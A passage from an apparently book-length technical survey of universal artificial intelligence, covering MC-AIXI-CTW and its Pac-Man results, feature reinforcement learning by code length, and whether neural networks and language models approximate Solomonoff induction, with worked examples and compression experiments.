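Veness and colleagues keep a separate tree for each bit of the percept, because a single tree would have to infer from the preceding bits which part of the reward or observation comes next. In their Pac-Man game a percept has 24 bits, so the agent uses 24 trees. The tree for the tenth bit can also use the first nine bits of the same percept as context.

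To choose an action, AIXI works out the best plan over a fixed number of future cycles, called the horizon. For each cycle, it takes the maximum over its actions and the average over the percepts that might follow. In Pac-Man there are 4 actions and up to 2^24 percepts per cycle, so a horizon of 4 cycles has up to 2^104 branches, or about 2 × 10^31, which is too many for any computer to search.

Monte Carlo search looks at a few hundred of them instead. Each simulation starts from the present history and has four stages:

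1. Follow the part of the search tree built so far, choosing actions by a rule described below and drawing percepts at random from the context trees' predictions.
2. On reaching a future that is not yet in the search tree, add it.
3. Continue with random actions up to the horizon.
4. Add up the rewards and use the total to update the average for every action on the path.

When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the best average. More time gives a better choice, and the averages converge to the values from the exhaustive search as the number of simulations grows.

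The rule for choosing actions in the simulations has to balance promising actions against neglected ones. It picks the action with the highest value of

average reward (scaled to lie between 0 and 1) + C × √(log(visits to this point) / (times this action was tried here))

Suppose C is 1 and the search has visited some point 100 times. It tried action A 80 times, averaging 0.6, and action B 20 times, averaging 0.5. With natural logarithms, the scores are 0.84 for A and 0.98 for B, so the next simulation tries B. B's bonus shrinks with each try, so if B keeps doing worse, the search goes back to A.

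Each simulated percept also updates the context trees, because an agent that had really seen it would predict differently afterwards. The agent reverses these updates before the next simulation. In Pac-Man, choosing a single move with 500 simulations of 4 cycles each takes about 5 million node updates, not counting the reversals.

### Eight small tasks

Veness and colleagues first let the agent learn while it took many random actions, then switched off this exploration and measured its average reward over 5,000 cycles. The table shows how much experience was enough for near-optimal play. "Cycles in reach" is the number of complete past cycles that fit into the depth of the trees. The last column is for a simpler search that compares only the immediate actions and assumes random play afterwards.

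| Task | Actions | Observation bits | Cycles in reach | Cycles of experience | Average reward | With the simpler search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor of four cells | 2 | 1 | 10 | 5,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 4 | 4 | 8 | 2,500 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 3 | 2 | 8 | 25,000 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended tiger | 4 | 3 | 7 | 50,000 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 4 | 1 | 23 | 25,000 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
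| Noughts and crosses | 9 | 18 | 2 | 500,000 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 3 | 2 | 5 | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5,000,000 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The tasks are tiny, but most require memory. In the cheese maze, the observation shows which of the four neighbouring cells are walls, and the maze's eleven cells produce only six different observations. In the grid, every observation is the same. The agent gets a reward when it reaches the bottom right corner and then starts again from a random cell, so it has to infer its position from its moves. An agent that could see its position would need 3.2 moves on average and would score 0.31. The blind agent scores 0.24, which is close to the best possible without that information.

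In the tiger task, one door hides a tiger and the other hides gold. Opening the tiger's door loses 100 points, and opening the other gains 10. Listening loses 1 point and gives the right answer 85 per cent of the time. Opening a door after one listen loses 6.5 points on average. When two listens agree, they are right 97 per cent of the time and opening a door gains 6.7 points on average, so the agent does well only if it combines what it heard in different cycles.

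The biased opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays at random, except that after winning with rock it plays rock again. The best strategy is to play scissors except right after the opponent wins with rock, when paper is certain to win. Against random play, scissors loses to rock one time in three but breaks even on average. The agent found this strategy, which earns an average of 0.25 per round.

Planning made a large difference only in the extended tiger task, where the agent must listen while seated and stand up before opening a door. Random play after standing up often opens the tiger's door, which probably explains why the simpler search did badly. Veness and colleagues conclude that in most of their tasks an accurate model mattered more than deep planning.

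They also compared the agent with two others that learn from histories. U-Tree, from 1996, grows a tree of contexts and splits a leaf when a statistical test indicates that the split would help predict future reward. Active-LZ adapts the Lempel–Ziv compression method to choosing actions. MC-AIXI-CTW matched or beat both on all eight tasks. Active-LZ learned much more slowly and could not handle noughts and crosses, because it has to go through every possible percept in each cycle. U-Tree did well on most tasks, but its statistical tests took so long that it completed only 50,000 cycles in two days.

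The comparison has weaknesses. No public version of U-Tree existed, so Veness and his colleagues wrote their own and made several design choices, although they tuned it separately for each task. They also tuned their own agent, using depths from 32 to 96 bits, horizons from 2 to 12 cycles and different schedules for random exploration. In theory a Bayesian agent needs no such schedule, because it explores whenever it expects the information to bring more reward than it gives up by exploring. With a horizon of a few cycles, however, the search often misses the benefits of exploring because they come too late. After 500,000 cycles of noughts and crosses, the learning agent was still choosing 61 per cent of its moves at random.

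### What the Pac-Man agent could see

The ninth task was a version of Pac-Man on a 17 × 17 maze with four ghosts. It has about 10^60 possible states, and nobody knows the best strategy. The agent received 16 bits that a program had computed from the state of the game. The screen itself would have taken far more bits than the trees could handle.

| Encoded in the observation | Bits | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
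| Which of the four neighbouring squares are walls | 4 | The layout of the maze and the agent's own position |
| Whether a ghost is in direct line of sight, in each direction | 4 | How far away a visible ghost is, and where the others are |
| Whether food is in direct line of sight, in each direction | 4 | Which squares still hold food |
| Whether there is food within 2, 3 or 4 squares | 3 | The direction of food that is near but out of sight |
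| Whether a power pill is active | 1 | What a power pill does |

The reward took another 8 bits. The agent gained 10 points for each pellet and 100 for clearing the maze, and it lost 1 for each move, 10 for running into a wall and 50 for being caught.

The agent's play improved with more experience and more simulations. By the end it avoided walls, looked for food and ran away from ghosts. It did not learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes moved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts nearby. The trees covered only the last three complete cycles and the search covered only the next four, so in an empty corridor the agent may have had nothing to guide it.

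Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describes these results as learning "without providing any domain knowledge". That is fair about the rules, since the agent had to discover by trial and error what its actions did and what ghosts were. But the designers had already separated ghosts from food and walls, worked out what was in line of sight and discarded everything else on the screen. The experiment provides good evidence that an agent can learn to act on well-chosen features, but none that the same agent could find those features in pixels.

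### Patterns outside the trees

Suppose a lamp flashes on every hundredth step, and the record has a 1 for each flash and a 0 otherwise. A short program prints this record, so Solomonoff induction's total loss on it is a small constant. A tree of depth 96 cannot represent the pattern, because the preceding 96 bits are all 0s at each of the last four steps of a period. The tree cannot distinguish these steps, so it learns to give a flash a probability of 1/4 at each one.

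The resulting loss is about 3.2 bits per period indefinitely, or about 32,000 bits in a million steps. Three more levels of depth would fix the problem in this example, but no fixed depth is enough for a game in which a door opens only if the player picked up a key at the beginning, however long ago that was.

Deeper trees also need more data, because each context needs its own. A full tree of depth 20 has about a million leaves, each with a probability to learn. The prior helps by favouring small trees until the evidence justifies larger ones. Even so, Veness and colleagues say that the agent would need prohibitive amounts of experience wherever good prediction requires a large tree, and that it would be unrealistic to expect it to cope with real images or sound. Researchers later turned to neural networks for images and sound.

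A guarantee still holds if the next percept depends, by a fixed rule, only on the last n cycles and the current action, and the trees are deep enough to cover those cycles. The expected total squared prediction error then grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of cycles, so the average error per cycle goes to zero. If the agent can also recover from any mistake, perfect planning with a suitable mixture of models will bring its average reward as close as one likes to the best possible, given enough cycles. Veness and his colleagues say their argument for applying this to the actual agent "isn't completely rigorous", because the theorem covers a countable set of models and the KT estimates amount to an uncountable one.

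AIXI's prediction theorem requires only that some program computes the environment. The tree agent trades most of that generality for speed, and nobody can check from inside a new environment whether that environment meets the stricter condition of the tree agent's theorem. But if prediction error stays high, that theorem implies that no tree in the mixture fits well.

### Choosing features by code length

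People chose the 16 observation bits in Pac-Man. In *Feature Reinforcement Learning*, Hutter (2009) set out to automate such choices. His example is a robot with a camera in an unknown environment. A designer can think of many image features that might be useful but doesn't know which of them will be.

The method searches for a feature map Φ, a rule that turns the whole history so far into one of a small number of states. The states should form a Markov decision process, in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. In chess against an opponent with a fixed strategy, for example, the current position is a sufficient state and the earlier moves can be discarded. There are fast, well-understood methods for finding good actions in small Markov decision processes.

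To compare maps, Hutter asks how briefly one could write down the resulting states and rewards:

Cost(Φ) = code length of the states, given the actions + code length of the rewards, given the states and actions

For n symbols of m possible kinds, the code length is

n × H + ((m − 1)/2) × log₂ n

where H is the entropy of the observed frequencies, in bits per symbol. It is 0 if all the symbols are the same and 1 if two kinds are equally common. The first term is the cost of the symbols once the frequencies are known. The second is the cost of stating the frequencies, at half of log₂ n bits each, since n observations cannot determine a frequency more precisely than to about 1/√n.

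The formula codes the next states separately for each combination of current state and action. It codes the rewards separately for each combination of current state, action and next state.

Suppose a lamp alternates between red and green, and the agent gets a reward of 1 when the lamp turns green and 0 when it turns red. The camera also shows whether a fly is on the lens, which is random. The agent has only one action. Over 16 steps, the lamp turns green 8 times, and the fly's comings and goings are spread evenly over all possible cases. Four maps are natural candidates.

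| State | Code length of states | Code length of rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of the lamp | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Nothing (a single state) | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Colour and fly | 28 | 4 | 32 |
| Fly | 19 | 20 | 39 |

In the first row, 8 steps leave red and all of them lead to green, so their entropy is 0 and stating the frequency takes half of log₂ 8, or 1.5 bits. The 8 steps from green take the same, which makes 3 bits for the states. The rewards are equally regular and take another 3 bits. With a single state, the states take no bits, but the 16 rewards look like coin flips and take 16 bits, plus 2 for their frequency.

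Hutter's cost function correctly ranks the colour alone first. But it ranks the full observation, colour and fly together, below the single-state map, which discards everything, even though the full observation predicts every reward and the single state predicts none. This happens because recording the fly takes one bit per step, exactly what the agent would save by predicting the rewards. More data doesn't help, since both totals grow by one bit per step.

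*Feature Markov Decision Processes* (2008) acknowledges this kind of problem, noting that coding the "spurious" states as well as the rewards probably penalises large sets of states too heavily. It proposes a cost that averages over the possible states and codes only the rewards. In *Feature Reinforcement Learning in Practice*, Nguyen, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) use a simpler remedy and weight the states and rewards differently. With a weight of 0.1 on the states and 0.9 on the rewards, the colour still has the lowest cost, at 3.0. The full observation now has a cost of 6.4, well below the 16.2 for the single state.

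Either way, the rewards determine which features matter. This partly solves the problem that somebody has to know in advance what preprocessing should keep. It works only if the rewards so far depend on the feature. If the fly carries a disease that will harm the agent next year, the cost function gives the agent no reason to track the fly now.

### Searching for a map

To find a map that does well on the cost function, Nguyen and colleagues searched among context trees in which each leaf is a state. They allowed only trees in which the current state, the next action and the next observation always determine the next state. A tree with the states 0, 11, 001 and 101 fails this test because, when a 1 arrives in state 0, the next state is 001 or 101, depending on the bit before the 0, which the state does not record.

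Even with two actions and two observations, there are 677 trees of depth 4 before this restriction, and about 2 × 10^11 of depth 6. The program therefore makes random changes to a tree and tends to keep those that reduce the cost. It runs several searches in parallel, some of which more readily accept changes that increase the cost, so that the search as a whole does not get stuck.

The agent first acts at random and uses the resulting history to pick a map. It then applies Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of the future reward for each action in each state. It adds the new experience to the history, searches for a better map and repeats. When it acts, the agent only looks up the action with the highest estimate, so it doesn't need to search over possible futures.

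Nguyen, Sunehag and Hutter report that on four tasks their agent outperformed U-Tree and Active-LZ and was competitive with MC-AIXI-CTW, while using less time and memory. Their agent uses a single tree, whereas MC-AIXI-CTW averages over all the trees, so the result suggests that on such small tasks one good tree soon holds nearly all the weight in the mixture. The agent shares the main limitation of MC-AIXI-CTW because its maps are also context trees of limited depth.

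The theory behind feature maps also has a gap. According to Kim and Lee's *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), Hutter proved in 2014 that for any environment, some map turns it into a Markov decision process whose best strategy is nearly optimal in the original environment. That theorem does not show how to learn the map. Peter Sunehag and Hutter had results in 2010 about learning maps, but those did not cover how well the agent then acts.

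### Logical features of the whole history

Veness and his colleagues had already suggested a way past the depth limit. A context tree branches at each level on one of the last D bits, but it could branch on the answer to any yes-or-no question about the history, such as whether the player has ever picked up the key. The same recursion would still average over all the trees, with the same amount of computation per bit plus whatever is needed to answer the questions. A tree of depth 1 would then be enough for the locked door.

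The difficulty is finding the right questions. In *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022), Samuel Yang-Zhao, Tianyu Wang and Kee Siong Ng, one of the builders of the original agent, combined this idea with Hutter's. They express candidate features in higher-order logic, a formal language that can state properties of whole histories and of networks. They select a subset using an adapted version of the feature reinforcement learning cost and apply a form of context tree weighting to the resulting states. They tested the method on controlling an epidemic in a large contact network, where the raw state is far too big for a tree over its bits.

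Such an agent can select its own features, but only from those that its logical language can express and that its designers included. However, it can use facts from any point in the past.

### Predicting rewards without predicting observations

MC-AIXI-CTW has to predict every bit of its observations because its search simulates whole percepts. Kim and Lee designed an agent that instead predicts each action's return, meaning the total reward over the next H cycles, with later rewards counting for less. It takes the action with the highest predicted return, apart from occasional random choices. Its trees use the observations as context but never assign probabilities to them. The online mixture for labelled films treats its inputs the same way.

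A return becomes known only H cycles later, so the record always lacks the latest returns. To handle this when H = 4, the practical version uses four sets of trees. Each set handles every fourth cycle, and by its next turn the return from its previous turn is known. The agent rounds the returns to a small number of levels, 9 in two of the tests and 13 in another.

In 2026, Kim and Lee compared this agent with MC-AIXI-CTW on three of the old tasks: rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4 × 4 grid. They ran each test eight times. Given the same computing time, the new agent earned more reward on all three, mainly because it spends no time on simulations.

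The comparison favours the newer agent because MC-AIXI-CTW ran with much less computation than it needs. It explored for 5,000 cycles in each task, while Veness and his colleagues needed 5 million cycles to reach near-optimal play in poker. On the grid it ran 40 simulations per move instead of 500. Kim and Lee say that MC-AIXI-CTW can reach optimal play with orders of magnitude more computation. The result therefore supports a claim about speed on small tasks, but is weak evidence about which agent is better when time is plentiful.

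In theory, the ideal version of their agent comes arbitrarily close to optimal behaviour in the long run if its mixture includes a correct predictor of its own returns. This condition is demanding because the returns depend on the agent's own future actions.

Predicting returns directly can also mislead an agent that learns from somebody else's record. Kim and Lee construct a game in which the player earns 1 for choosing action 1 at every step of a round. Starting with any other action earns a sure reward, say 0.3, and starting with action 1 but then deviating earns nothing. Suppose the record comes from a clumsy player who, after starting with action 1, completes the round only 15 per cent of the time. In that record, starting with action 1 earns 0.15 on average and the alternatives earn 0.3, so the agent avoids action 1, although it could earn 1 every time by choosing it throughout. AIXI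 would not make this mistake, because it learns how the game responds to each sequence of actions and can plan a round that the clumsy player seldom finished.

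## Neural networks and language models as approximate universal predictors

Context tree weighting averages over its sources with a recursion that its inventors worked out by hand. A neural network, a formula with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers called weights, can learn to predict like such an average from examples alone. Training adjusts the weights to lower the network's logarithmic loss on each next symbol across many sequences. Large language models are trained the same way on text, so several researchers have described them as approximations of Solomonoff induction. Others reject this description, partly because the two sides mean different things by "approximation".

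### Why log loss produces a mixture

Suppose we train a neural network on 1,600 sequences, 800 from a program that prints 1 forever and 800 from a fair coin. All 800 of the program's sequences begin with 111, as do about 100 of the coin's. Of these roughly 900 sequences, about 850 continue with another 1. Log loss is lowest when the predicted probability matches the actual frequency, so the best probability to assign to another 1 after 111 is about 850/900, or 17/18. A Bayesian who started with even odds between the two sources would calculate the same probability, but the network only has to match frequencies and is never told which source produced which sequence.

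The general argument takes one line. Let ξ be the mixture that generates the training sequences, with each source weighted by its share of them, and let ρ be the network's probabilities. Then

expected log loss of ρ = H(ξ) + D(ξ‖ρ)

Here H(ξ) is the entropy of the mixture, the lowest average loss any predictor can achieve. D(ξ‖ρ), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the network's average extra loss in bits. It is zero only if the network predicts exactly like the mixture. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network narrows down the source through its internal activity as it processes the sequence. Researchers call this meta-learning because the network has learned how to learn.

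The argument assumes that the network can represent the mixture and that training finds it. Researchers can check this for simple families of sources, because the exact Bayesian answer is available. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, review several such checks, most of them their own. Networks trained on flips of coins with different biases matched the Bayesian predictions, and their internal states tracked the counts of heads and tails. Other networks learned to follow a coin whose bias changed at hidden moments. The training data supply the prior, so these networks did worse when the changes followed a different pattern from the one in training, just as a Bayesian with the wrong prior would.

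### Training on random programs

Training a network on the output of random programs can make it imitate Solomonoff's mixture. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) were the first to do this, in *Learning Universal Predictors*. Sampling from the mixture requires only running a random program and recording its output, even though nobody can calculate the mixture itself.

Their universal machine, BrainPhoque, has seven instructions, which move a pointer along a tape, raise or lower the number under the pointer, copy that number to the output, and jump to another part of the program. They gave each program 200 memory cells and stopped it after 1,000 steps or 256 output symbols. They drew instructions from a biased distribution because most random programs print nothing of interest. This raised the yield of interesting programs by a factor of 137.

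They also proved that such a bias keeps the mixture universal under three mild conditions. The sampling distribution must be computable, it must give every finite string a nonzero probability, and the probability it gives to the beginning of a program must shrink to zero as that beginning gets longer. The biased mixture is then the ordinary mixture for some other universal machine.

The experiments compared five kinds of network, each in three sizes. Four were recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and carry a memory of fixed size. These were a plain version, one with an added stack, one with an added tape, and the LSTM, a 1997 design that holds on to information for longer. The fifth was the transformer, the design behind most language models, which compares each symbol directly with all the earlier ones. The largest transformer had only six layers. Each network trained on 64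 million sequences of up to 256 symbols, about 16 billion symbols in all.

| Training data | Yardstick | Result at the training length |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences from random context trees | Context tree weighting, which is optimal here | The largest transformer matched it and the largest LSTM came close |
| 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings | Regret and accuracy on the answers | The largest transformer did best by a clear margin |
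| Output of random programs | A limit based on the program behind each sequence | All the networks beat it, and larger ones did better |

The context-tree result is the most informative because the optimum is known. The largest transformer's predictions are almost identical to those of context tree weighting, even on single sequences.

The yardstick for random programs is much looser. If a k-bit program prints a sequence, the ideal mixture loses at most k bits on it. Grau-Moya and colleagues took k from the program they had sampled, after removing redundant instructions. But a 50-bit random program may print a row of zeros that a 10-bit program also prints, so the ideal mixture loses at most 10 bits. A network that loses 40 bits on that sequence is within the 50-bit bound but at least 30 bits worse than the ideal. The networks lost more on sequences from longer programs, as expected from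 the theory.

Networks trained on random programs also did better than uniform guessing on the other two kinds of data, although the gain in accuracy on the algorithmic tasks was small. The researchers say they cannot guarantee that the networks are universal in the way that ideal Solomonoff induction is.

### Failure on longer sequences

When Grau-Moya and colleagues ran the trained networks on sequences of 1,024 symbols, the LSTMs performed fairly well, but the transformers failed on both the context-tree data and the algorithmic tasks. Context tree weighting does not have this problem, because its counts work the same way at any length.

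A transformer processes all its symbols at once, so it needs a separate signal for their order. These transformers added a code to each symbol, computed from the sines and cosines of its position. Their training did not include the codes for positions 257 to 1,024. Genewein and colleagues call this the likely cause but report no new experiment. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026), which interprets language models through a layered version of Solomonoff's method, cites them for the same explanation but omits "likely". Retraining the same transformers with codes that mark only the distance between two symbols would test the explanation directly.

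Whatever caused the failure, training did nothing to prevent it, because the loss covered only the first 256 symbols. Two networks that make the same predictions for those symbols have the same training loss, however much they differ afterwards.

### What a small gap can cost

Training never removes the gap D(ξ‖ρ) completely. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, worked out what a remaining gap of η bits can cost. For a source with prior weight w, the network's expected total squared error is at most about

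1.1 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w)

The first term also appears in the ideal's bound. The second can be enormous for rare sources.

Suppose a predictor copies the mixture perfectly except after one history that has probability one in a billion under the mixture. After that history, it gives each bit probability 1/2 for the next 10 million steps. Each of these predictions adds at most one bit to the expected loss after that history, so the expected total loss over all histories rises by at most 0.01 bits. No ordinary test would detect this. But if a deterministic source with a weight of about one in a billion always produces this history, the predictor adds 1/2 to the squared error on that source at each of the 10 million steps. That adds up to 5 million, while the mixture's total squared error on the same source is at most about 21.

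Li and Teng prove that such cases exist for infinitely many sources of the universal mixture. But the excess error is only of order η when averaged over sources in proportion to their weights. In intermediate cases, where a test gives no source more than C times its share in training, the bound grows like log C + Cη.

A language model can therefore do very well on average and still fail badly on patterns that are rare in its training data. This matters for the dispute below because some of the evidence comes from text and some from digit streams that few people would write.

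### Prediction as compression

Arithmetic coding uses a predictor to compress a file to about as many bits as the predictor's total log loss, measured in base 2. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it in proportion to the predicted probabilities of the possible next symbols. It keeps the part that belongs to the symbol that arrives, then repeats the process on that part for the next symbol. The final interval's width equals the probability that the predictor gave to the whole file, and a number inside it takes about −log₂(width) bits to write down. If a predictor gives probability 0.9 to the correct value of each of 1,000 bits, the file shrinks to about 152 bits, plus one or two. The receiver recovers the symbols by running the same predictor and dividing the interval in the same way. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) notes that the amount of compression depends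 almost entirely on the quality of the predictions.

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, used arithmetic coding to turn language models into compressors. They tested small transformers trained on Wikipedia text and two large models, Meta's Llama 2 and DeepMind's Chinchilla, on a billion bytes of Wikipedia, patches of ImageNet photographs and recorded speech from LibriSpeech. Genewein and colleagues give the image and speech figures for the largest Chinchilla model, which has 70 billion weights and was trained on text. The last column shows the calculated amount of data one would have to compress before the model's advantage makes up for its own size, at two bytes per weight.

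| Data | Chinchilla's file, as share of the original | Specialised format | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image patches | 48.0% | 61.7% (PNG) | About 1,000 GB |
| Speech | 21.0% | 30.3% (FLAC) | About 1,500 GB |

A model trained on text compresses audio better than a format designed for audio. Nobody tuned the model for audio, so it must be picking up regularities in the bytes as it processes them.

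But the receiver also needs the model, which takes up about 140 GB and saves 93 MB compared with FLAC on 1 GB of speech. If we count the model's size, every model with billions of weights compresses 1 GB of data, including text, less than the standard methods do. Each file size has a best model size, beyond which extra weights take up more space than they save.

Genewein and colleagues describe experiments by David Heurtel-Depeiges and others with much smaller networks, of up to 20 million weights, or about 40 MB. Even with the network's size added to the compressed size, some of these networks beat both general and specialised compressors on 1 GB of data, but only on the kinds of data they had trained on. A network trained on text and images was no use for compressing audio. The ability to compress unfamiliar kinds of data seems to appear between 20 million and a few billion weights, but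 nobody yet knows at what size or why.

Solomonoff's mixture always counts the full length of a program. As a single hypothesis with its weights included, the largest Chinchilla model would be over a trillion bits long, and its prior weight would be 2 to the power of minus its length in bits. The sender and receiver can avoid transmitting the weights by starting with identical untrained networks and training them in step on each piece of the file after it has been encoded and decoded. Only the training code, which is short, then counts toward the program's length. This method doesn't justify Chinchilla's compression figures, because the model had already learned from a huge amount of text outside the file.

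### From the raw stream to the model

These systems all preprocess their data. The table gives the main steps.

| Step | What the model receives | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Tokeniser | Text as numbered pieces, often whole words | Letters as separate symbols |
| Fixed-length chunks | Pieces of a set length, each read afresh | Anything learned from earlier pieces |
| Image patches | Squares of 64 × 64 pixels | The rest of the photograph |
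| Context window | The latest symbols, up to a set number | Everything older |

In theory, the tokeniser harms the approximation least. One can turn the tokens back into the original text, so tokenising changes the length of the shortest program that produces the stream by at most about the length of the tokeniser's program. In practice, the model has to learn from data which letters each token contains.

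Splitting a stream into chunks can increase a predictor's total regret. Suppose a predictor incurs up to 100 bits of regret while working out what kind of source it faces. On an unbroken stream of a million bits, this happens once. With 256-bit chunks, it may happen again in each of about 3,900 chunks, for a total of up to 390,000 bits. Splitting an image into patches has the same effect, because if a brick wall fills a photograph, the model has to learn the brick pattern again in every patch.

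The context window limits a network much as the depth limit restricts a context tree. If the player picked up a key before the window began, the network's input no longer includes that event. Within the window, however, a network can use any feature it has learned to compute, while a context tree has to split on the most recent bits in order.

### What Wan and Mei prove

*Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (Wan and Mei, 2025) makes the strongest claim for language models. For any text x, Wan and Mei build a program from a language model's weights, an arithmetic code for x, the number of decoding steps and a random seed. The program decodes x and then uses the seed to write a continuation. Its output begins with x, so it contributes to M(x).

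The sum of these programs' weights over all seeds is a lower bound on M(x). Better training shortens the code for x, which raises the bound towards M(x). After normalisation, the bound gives the same next-token probabilities as the language model.

This gives a lower bound on M, but the proof does not show that the bound is close to M, which is needed to conclude that the language model predicts like M. The proof's formula adds two bits per token to the model's log loss, so after 1,000 tokens the bound is at least about 2,000 bits too low. This part looks repairable, because arithmetic coding needs only a bit or two extra for the whole text. The construction also works for any predictor, good or bad, that can drive an arithmetic coder. According to their critics, discussed below, Wan and Mei's later version calls the result a computable surrogate and explicitly assumes that it is close to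 M.

The proof also leaves out the length of the model. Since the weights are fixed after training, Wan and Mei build them into the universal machine. This is valid in theory because changing the machine alters program lengths by at most a constant, but for a model of Chinchilla's size that constant is about 1.1 trillion bits.

The theory predicts that the most useful examples to put in a prompt are those on which the model had little confidence in the right answer. Choosing such examples improved results in spam, emotion and news classification, especially for smaller models. But this is weak evidence for the theory, because almost any account of learning implies that a learner gains more from what it does not yet know.

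### Short programs from where we stand

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give a reason not to count the model's length. They start from the fact that data alone never determine a prediction. Suppose a function on the numbers 0 to 18 maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit, and the same number of them give each possible value at 0. Most people guess that the function returns its input, which gives 0 at 0, but a certain cubic formula fits just as well and gives 9. Any learner that does better than chance must favour some functions over others before it sees any data.

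One proposal is to favour programs that are short for someone with access to all the information that exists at the time. The full text of *Hamlet* is long, but a computer with an internet connection can fetch it with a one-line command. From this "information vantage point", another predictor can beat Solomonoff induction only to the extent that its own code already contains information about the data. A language model's weights would count as available information if they existed before the data did.

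They argue that frontier AI systems roughly approximate this ideal, and they call the evidence preliminary. Part of the argument is historical. In image recognition, networks that learned their own features overtook hand-designed ones, and designs with even less built-in structure have since largely replaced those networks. Leading models have also moved towards designs that can carry out any computation. Both trends suggest that general learners win when data and computing power are plentiful, but neither measures how far any system is from the ideal. (Marcus Hutter is also a co-author of the work on random programs, the compression study and the 2026 review, so much of the favourable evidence comes from one circle of researchers.)

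### The case for statistical compression

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim take the opposing view in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (January 2026, since expanded). They argue that log loss makes a model fit the conditional frequencies in its data, whatever they are, and that the objective gives no extra weight to shorter programs. They also argue that more computing power improves the fit but does not make the objective favor shorter programs.

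This is correct about the objective and consistent with the results on random programs, where the preference for short programs came from the data, because short programs are more likely to come up by chance. Language models are trained on text from people. It is an empirical question whether such text favours short programs in a similar way, and it can't be settled from the form of the loss or from Wan and Mei's construction.

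Zenil and colleagues therefore tested 26 language models from five families, with 0.8 to 35 billion weights. They gave the models streams of digits from a fixed class of 177,591 programs and recorded their predictions for the next digit. They compared these predictions with those of the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator, the counting rule inside context trees, which uses only how often each symbol occurs. A mixture that gives this rule a weight of 0.10 can never do more than 3.32 bits worse than the rule itself.

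None of the models stayed within that limit. After 24 digits, the best model trailed by 4.5 bits, the median by 36.5 and the worst by 128. The worst model did worse than giving all ten digits equal probability, which would have produced a total loss of only 80 bits. The models also assigned probability to continuations that no program in the class produces.

The limit of 3.32 bits assumes a weight of 0.10 for the counting rule, but other weights are possible. Solomonoff's mixture sets the rule's weight by its program length, and a deficit of 36.5 bits would fit a weight of one in 97 billion, or a program of about 36 bits. A deficit that never stops growing is stronger evidence, because no mixture that contains the rule can produce one. Over 256 digits, the deficits of the three best models settled at 7 to 13 bits, as they would for such a mixture, while those of others kept growing. The test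 therefore counts against most of the 26 models but is less clear about the best three.

Two features of the test weaken it further. Many of the models were compressed, to as few as 1.9 bits per weight. The measure closest to Solomonoff's weighting mostly tracked how much probability the models gave to symbols outside the stream's alphabet, so it may show how well a model had recognised the format rather than how it weighs programs. Streams of this kind are also rare in ordinary text, so Li and Teng would predict large errors on them even from a model that imitates its training mixture well on average.

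Language models also appear to depart from Bayesian prediction of any kind. Suppose a Bayesian gives the next flip of a coin a 60 per cent chance of heads. Their forecast for the flip after it, averaged over the possible results of the first, must also be 60 per cent. Genewein and colleagues report that Fabian Falck and others found systematic violations of this rule in leading models, but reply that the theory guarantees Bayesian behaviour only after perfect training.

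### Measurements that could decide it

| Source | What "approximation" means | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Wan and Mei | A lower bound on M that rises as training loss falls | How far the code for a text exceeds the length of a short program that prints it |
| Ebtekar and colleagues | Doing nearly as well as any method within reach | Whether some simple, available method keeps pulling ahead |
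| Li and Teng | A small average extra loss on the training mixture | Loss on fresh data from the same sources |
| Zenil and colleagues | Weighting by program length, with limited regret | Whether the deficit against a counting rule levels off |

A sharper test would use streams that have short programs but in which all symbols are equally frequent. One example is a list in which each number comes from multiplying the previous one by 21, adding 11 and keeping only the last three digits. The list runs through all 1,000 possible numbers before it repeats, so a predictor that only counts how often each number has occurred loses about 10 bits or more on each one, or some 10,000 bits in the first cycle. A program for the list might take 100 or 200 bits, and the ideal mixture's total loss would stop growing near that figure. If a language model's total loss also levelled off, and did so later for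 rules with longer programs, that would support the view that it weighs programs. If its loss stayed near 10 bits per number, that would support the statistical view, provided that the rule is simple enough for the model to compute in a single step.

A model can also write the program itself. *The KoLMogorov Test* (2025) tested how well models could write the shortest code that prints a given sequence. A model with 8 billion weights, trained for the task, compressed artificial sequences to 0.38 of their length. This was better than the standard program gzip, and decompression did not require the model. But all the models did poorly on sequences of 64 symbols, and the skill did not carry over well from artificial data to real recordings.

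Training may be part of the difficulty. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw et al., 2026) introduces a training objective for transformers that explicitly rewards short descriptions. On an algorithmic task, this objective favoured a simple solution that generalised well, but standard training methods failed to find it from a random initialisation.

Zenil and colleagues exempt some of the newest systems, such as Fable and Astra, from their verdict. These systems combine neural networks with explicit program building, which in their view makes them better, though still limited, candidates for this kind of induction. A system that writes candidate programs, runs them and keeps those that reproduce the data searches programs directly. It needs its next-token predictor only to generate the candidates.

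## A program for the whole universe plus the observer's location

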